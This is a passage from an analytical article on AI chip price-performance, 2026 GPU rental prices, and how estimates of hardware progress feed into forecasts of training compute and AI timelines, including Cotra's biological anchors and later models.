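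The rows can't be joined into one series, because contracts, trades and advertised prices differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Within each source, though, prices moved in the same direction. On Nvidia's earnings call in November, finance chief Colette Kress said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

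Renters gained little by moving to a newer chip. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in FP16, but a Nebius customer who switched from an H100 at September's price to a B200 at October's got only about 3% more peak speed per dollar. A buyer paying Epoch AI's prices would have gained about 76% by choosing a GB200 over an H100. When chips are scarce, their owners can keep most of that gain by charging higher rents.

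The 2026 increases reversed part of an earlier decline in rental prices. IntuitionLabs, citing another SemiAnalysis index, puts an H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026, a fall of 57%, which shows that a shortage can end.

The next gain in performance per dollar for buyers depends on Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, its first quarter of volume sales. Blackwell had a similar share of spending in late 2024, just before Epoch AI's average began its steepest climb. Another large gain in 2027 is therefore plausible if Rubin's price rises by less than its performance, but the evidence on prices so far suggests a smaller gain in 2026. If the average stayed flat through 2026, extending Epoch AI's fit to 16 quarters would lower its growth estimate from 49% to about 41% a year.

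## How forecasts of computing power and AI timelines use the trend

Forecasters use the growth rate to estimate how much training compute a future budget will buy. For a developer that buys its own chips, four factors determine the total:

training compute = spending on chips × peak FLOP/s per dollar × running time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on H100s at $30,000 each and runs them for 100 days at 40% utilization. Each dollar buys a peak of 33 billion FP16 operations per second, so the run totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chart's FP32 measure would give about a fifteenth of that. A forecaster can use the chart's growth rate, but its values are far too low for estimating the compute used in modern training.

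### What drove the growth in training compute

The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives the growth from everything else, about 1.4-fold a year, which includes more chip performance per dollar, higher utilization and shorter number formats. Longer training runs also count toward this remainder if cost means the purchase price of the chips, but not if it means the price of the hours used.

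Growth of 1.43-fold a year means doubling every 1.9 years. That is between the 2.46 years from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's chip list and the 1.7 years from Epoch AI's spending data, but it is too imprecise to determine which is closer to the truth. The two figures used to calculate the growth rate are rounded, and their unrounded values could put it anywhere from about 1.27 to 1.59.

Training compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, mostly because of higher spending. If the two growth rates held throughout, spending contributed a factor of about 1,300 and everything else a factor of about 8.

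Spending on computing has not stalled yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. With performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, world spending on these chips must be growing about 1.7-fold. A developer whose spending grows 3.5-fold a year therefore buys a larger share of the world's chips every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

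### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the training compute required by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend.

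For hardware, she assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years from around 2025. She did not fit this rate to a list of chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's study for Epoch AI quotes her describing it as slower than Moore's law, which she puts at one to two years per doubling, but faster than the trend from roughly 2008 to 2018, which she puts at three to four. The study's own result of 2.46 years came two years after her forecast, so it supports her assumption but was not its source.

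Her starting level was also close, though too low by a factor of about two. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. An H100 running at 40% of its FP16 peak provides about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar when rented at $1.70 an hour, SemiAnalysis's figure for October 2025.

The required compute was far more uncertain than the hardware trend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's distribution for required compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent most of her time on that estimate and relatively little on price-performance. By comparison, using a doubling time of 1.7 years instead of 2.46 changes the growth in price-performance over 25 years by a factor of 23, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

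Cotra's forecasts of spending and algorithms were less accurate than her hardware forecast. She forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. Doubling every two years is 1.4-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI's dashboard shows 3.5-fold. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, but later estimates are several times faster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what companies plan to do. Crox found that both Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose model of AI takeoff came out in 2023, had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

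### Later models

In Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, hardware progress depends on research effort, and AI systems do a growing share of that research as they become more capable. GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI automation and economic growth, also makes the rate of hardware improvement depend on investment in research. In models like these, the historical trend helps to show how much research each doubling has required, but the model calculates the future rate. A faster historical trend makes research look more productive, which speeds up the later feedback between AI and hardware.

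Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is closer to Cotra's method. Users enter assumptions about investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress, and the model estimates the probability that someone trains transformative AI in each year. It calculates the available "physical FLOP" from investment and price-performance, then adjusts for better algorithms. It estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from neural scaling laws, the measured relations between an AI model's training compute and the quality of its predictions.

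Estimates of past training costs also use the trend. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, slower than the dashboard's current figure. Developers usually start a training run some time after its chips are released, so the researchers reduced the chips' value to match Epoch AI's earlier finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning hardware doubled every 2.1 years. A chip released two years before a run was valued at about half its launch price. A faster trend would lower the estimated cost of runs on older chips.

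The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, depends much less on prices. Romeo Dean projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, multiplying 1.65-fold growth in chip production by 1.35-fold growth in performance per chip. A price rise like those of 2026 changes who can afford the chips, but it doesn't change the total computing power in a forecast of this kind.

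Forecasters mostly take their hardware rates directly from Epoch AI rather than from the Our World in Data chart. Crox did so, and Cotra wrote before Epoch AI existed. Even Our World in Data didn't take the 2.5-year figure in "Scaling up" from its own chart. "Scaling up" cites the figure in a closing passage, alongside growing investment, as a reason to expect more capable AI, but calculates nothing from it. The article also reports that training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010. On those two figures, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the growth, measured in doublings.

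### When the doubling time matters

It is easiest to see how much a forecast depends on the hardware rate by calculating how long a thousandfold rise in training compute, or about ten doublings, would take. The table assumes that running time and utilization stay the same.

| Growth in spending | Years at a 2.46-year doubling | Years at a 1.7-year doubling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 16.9 | 7.6 |
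| 3% a year, roughly as fast as GDP | 22.2 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| Doubling every two years (Cotra) | 11.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 3.5-fold a year (Epoch AI's dashboard) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

When spending grows 3.5-fold a year, switching from one hardware estimate to the other moves the date by only four months. By that date, the developer is spending about 280 times as much as at the start with the slower hardware trend, and about 180 times as much with the faster one. Once spending stops growing, the same switch moves the date by more than seven years.

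Spending may reach a ceiling much sooner than Cotra expected. Her ceiling is 1% of US GDP, which was about $210 billion in 2020. Starting from her $1 billion run in 2025, spending would take about 15 years to reach that sum if it doubled every two years, but little more than four if it grew 3.5-fold a year. The ceiling is a guess, and developers may stop well short of it or exceed it. But if spending does level off around 2030, the rate of hardware improvement will become the main influence on training compute a decade earlier than in her model.

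Spending has kept growing past its predicted limit before. *On AI and Compute* describes an argument Ryan Carey made when OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest projects was doubling every 3.5 months. Compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so Carey argued that the growth came mostly from higher spending, which even firms the size of Google could sustain for no more than about two and a half years. He was right about what drove the growth. It has slowed to a doubling every 5.2 months since 2020, but that is still far faster than better hardware alone could deliver.

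### Physical limits

A forecast that assumes flat spending depends on the hardware trend lasting for decades, which it may not. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, projects that GPUs built from today's kind of transistor will stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035. It combines a model of how a GPU's features determine its speed with a model of how those features change, and assumes that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the progress in its dataset of 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

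The projected ceiling is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, reaches 0.8 × 10¹⁴, so the remaining gain would be between about 25% and about twelvefold, far short of a thousandfold.

The ceiling applies to FP32 speed per GPU, though, and gives little information about tensor cores, shorter number formats or price. *Predicting GPU Performance* was meant to forecast FLOP/s per dollar, but its researchers said in a discussion of the paper that price developments were too hard to estimate. Prices could keep falling after speeds level off. If Nvidia's margin is about 75%, selling chips at cost would quadruple performance per dollar, a one-time gain equal to about five years of progress at the 2.46-year doubling time. I would therefore treat the 24.5 and 16.9 years in the table as a measure of how sensitive the forecast is, not as predictions.

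### Hardware compared with algorithms

A common objection to this focus on hardware is that algorithms now contribute much more. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than the billion-dollar cluster above would do in 100 days.

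Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some examples from Kaplan in which capabilities rose while pretraining, the main stage of training, barely improved. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these gains still had hardware costs.

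Calculating hardware's share of growth in effective compute requires a rate for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Combined with 5-fold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 30-fold a year. The growth in training compute comes from a roughly 3.5-fold increase in spending and a remaining 1.43-fold increase that includes better hardware. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 53% of the growth in effective compute, spending for 37%, and the remainder for about 10%.

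Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates of hardware progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, compared with the threefold gain Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. The higher estimate measures how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A commenter objected that the higher estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. I find that objection persuasive for progress at the frontier. But across the whole range, from 3-fold to 60-fold, the part that includes hardware supplies only between 13% and 6% of the growth in effective compute.

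Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. A hardware improvement of 49% a year would account for about 16% of that decline on a logarithmic scale. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later, when hardware would account for about a quarter of the decline.

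In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell among models with the same score. They counted only models with a higher score or a lower cost than earlier ones. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

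Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the analysis with open-weight models only. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. Prices fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. The researchers removed the effect of hardware progress and attribute the remaining declines, about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, to algorithms.

The hardware adjustment contains an error. Rahman found that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, but the adjustment uses a 30% annual fall in cost. That is equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar, so the adjustment divides by 1.43 instead of 1.30. Dividing by 1.30 gives about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold for algorithms, while Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% would give 3.1-fold for both. Neither change alters the conclusion that algorithms contributed more than hardware, and the 90% interval for the science test, 1.5- to 6.8-fold,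 is much wider than the correction.

### Why compute still limits research

Hardware is more important than its small share of past growth suggests if finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing. Researchers have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips. Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

A rough calculation suggests that a typical final training run costs less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $165 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour. Most of the rest of the spending presumably pays for experiments and for serving customers, and cheaper hardware helps with both.

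Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff and budget, a 49% improvement in performance per dollar would make software progress about 20% faster, and a 33% improvement would make it about 14% faster. Better hardware therefore allows both larger training runs and more experiments. These estimates depend on assumed exponents, and AI systems that do research add to the labour term.

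Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so part of their benefit appears only when compute grows. He expects this to have only a small effect on whether AI could speed up its own development through software alone. Conversely, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must work hard just to keep utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger. Standard accounts attribute the result to growth in compute, although much of the work is software.

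*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human. In the paper's model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If spending stopped rising and training compute grew only as fast as performance per dollar, compute growth would fall from 5-fold a year to 1.49- or 1.33-fold. Time horizons would then take four to six times as long to double. The model assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software without more compute, so it can't be used to determine whether better algorithms would make up for the slowdown.
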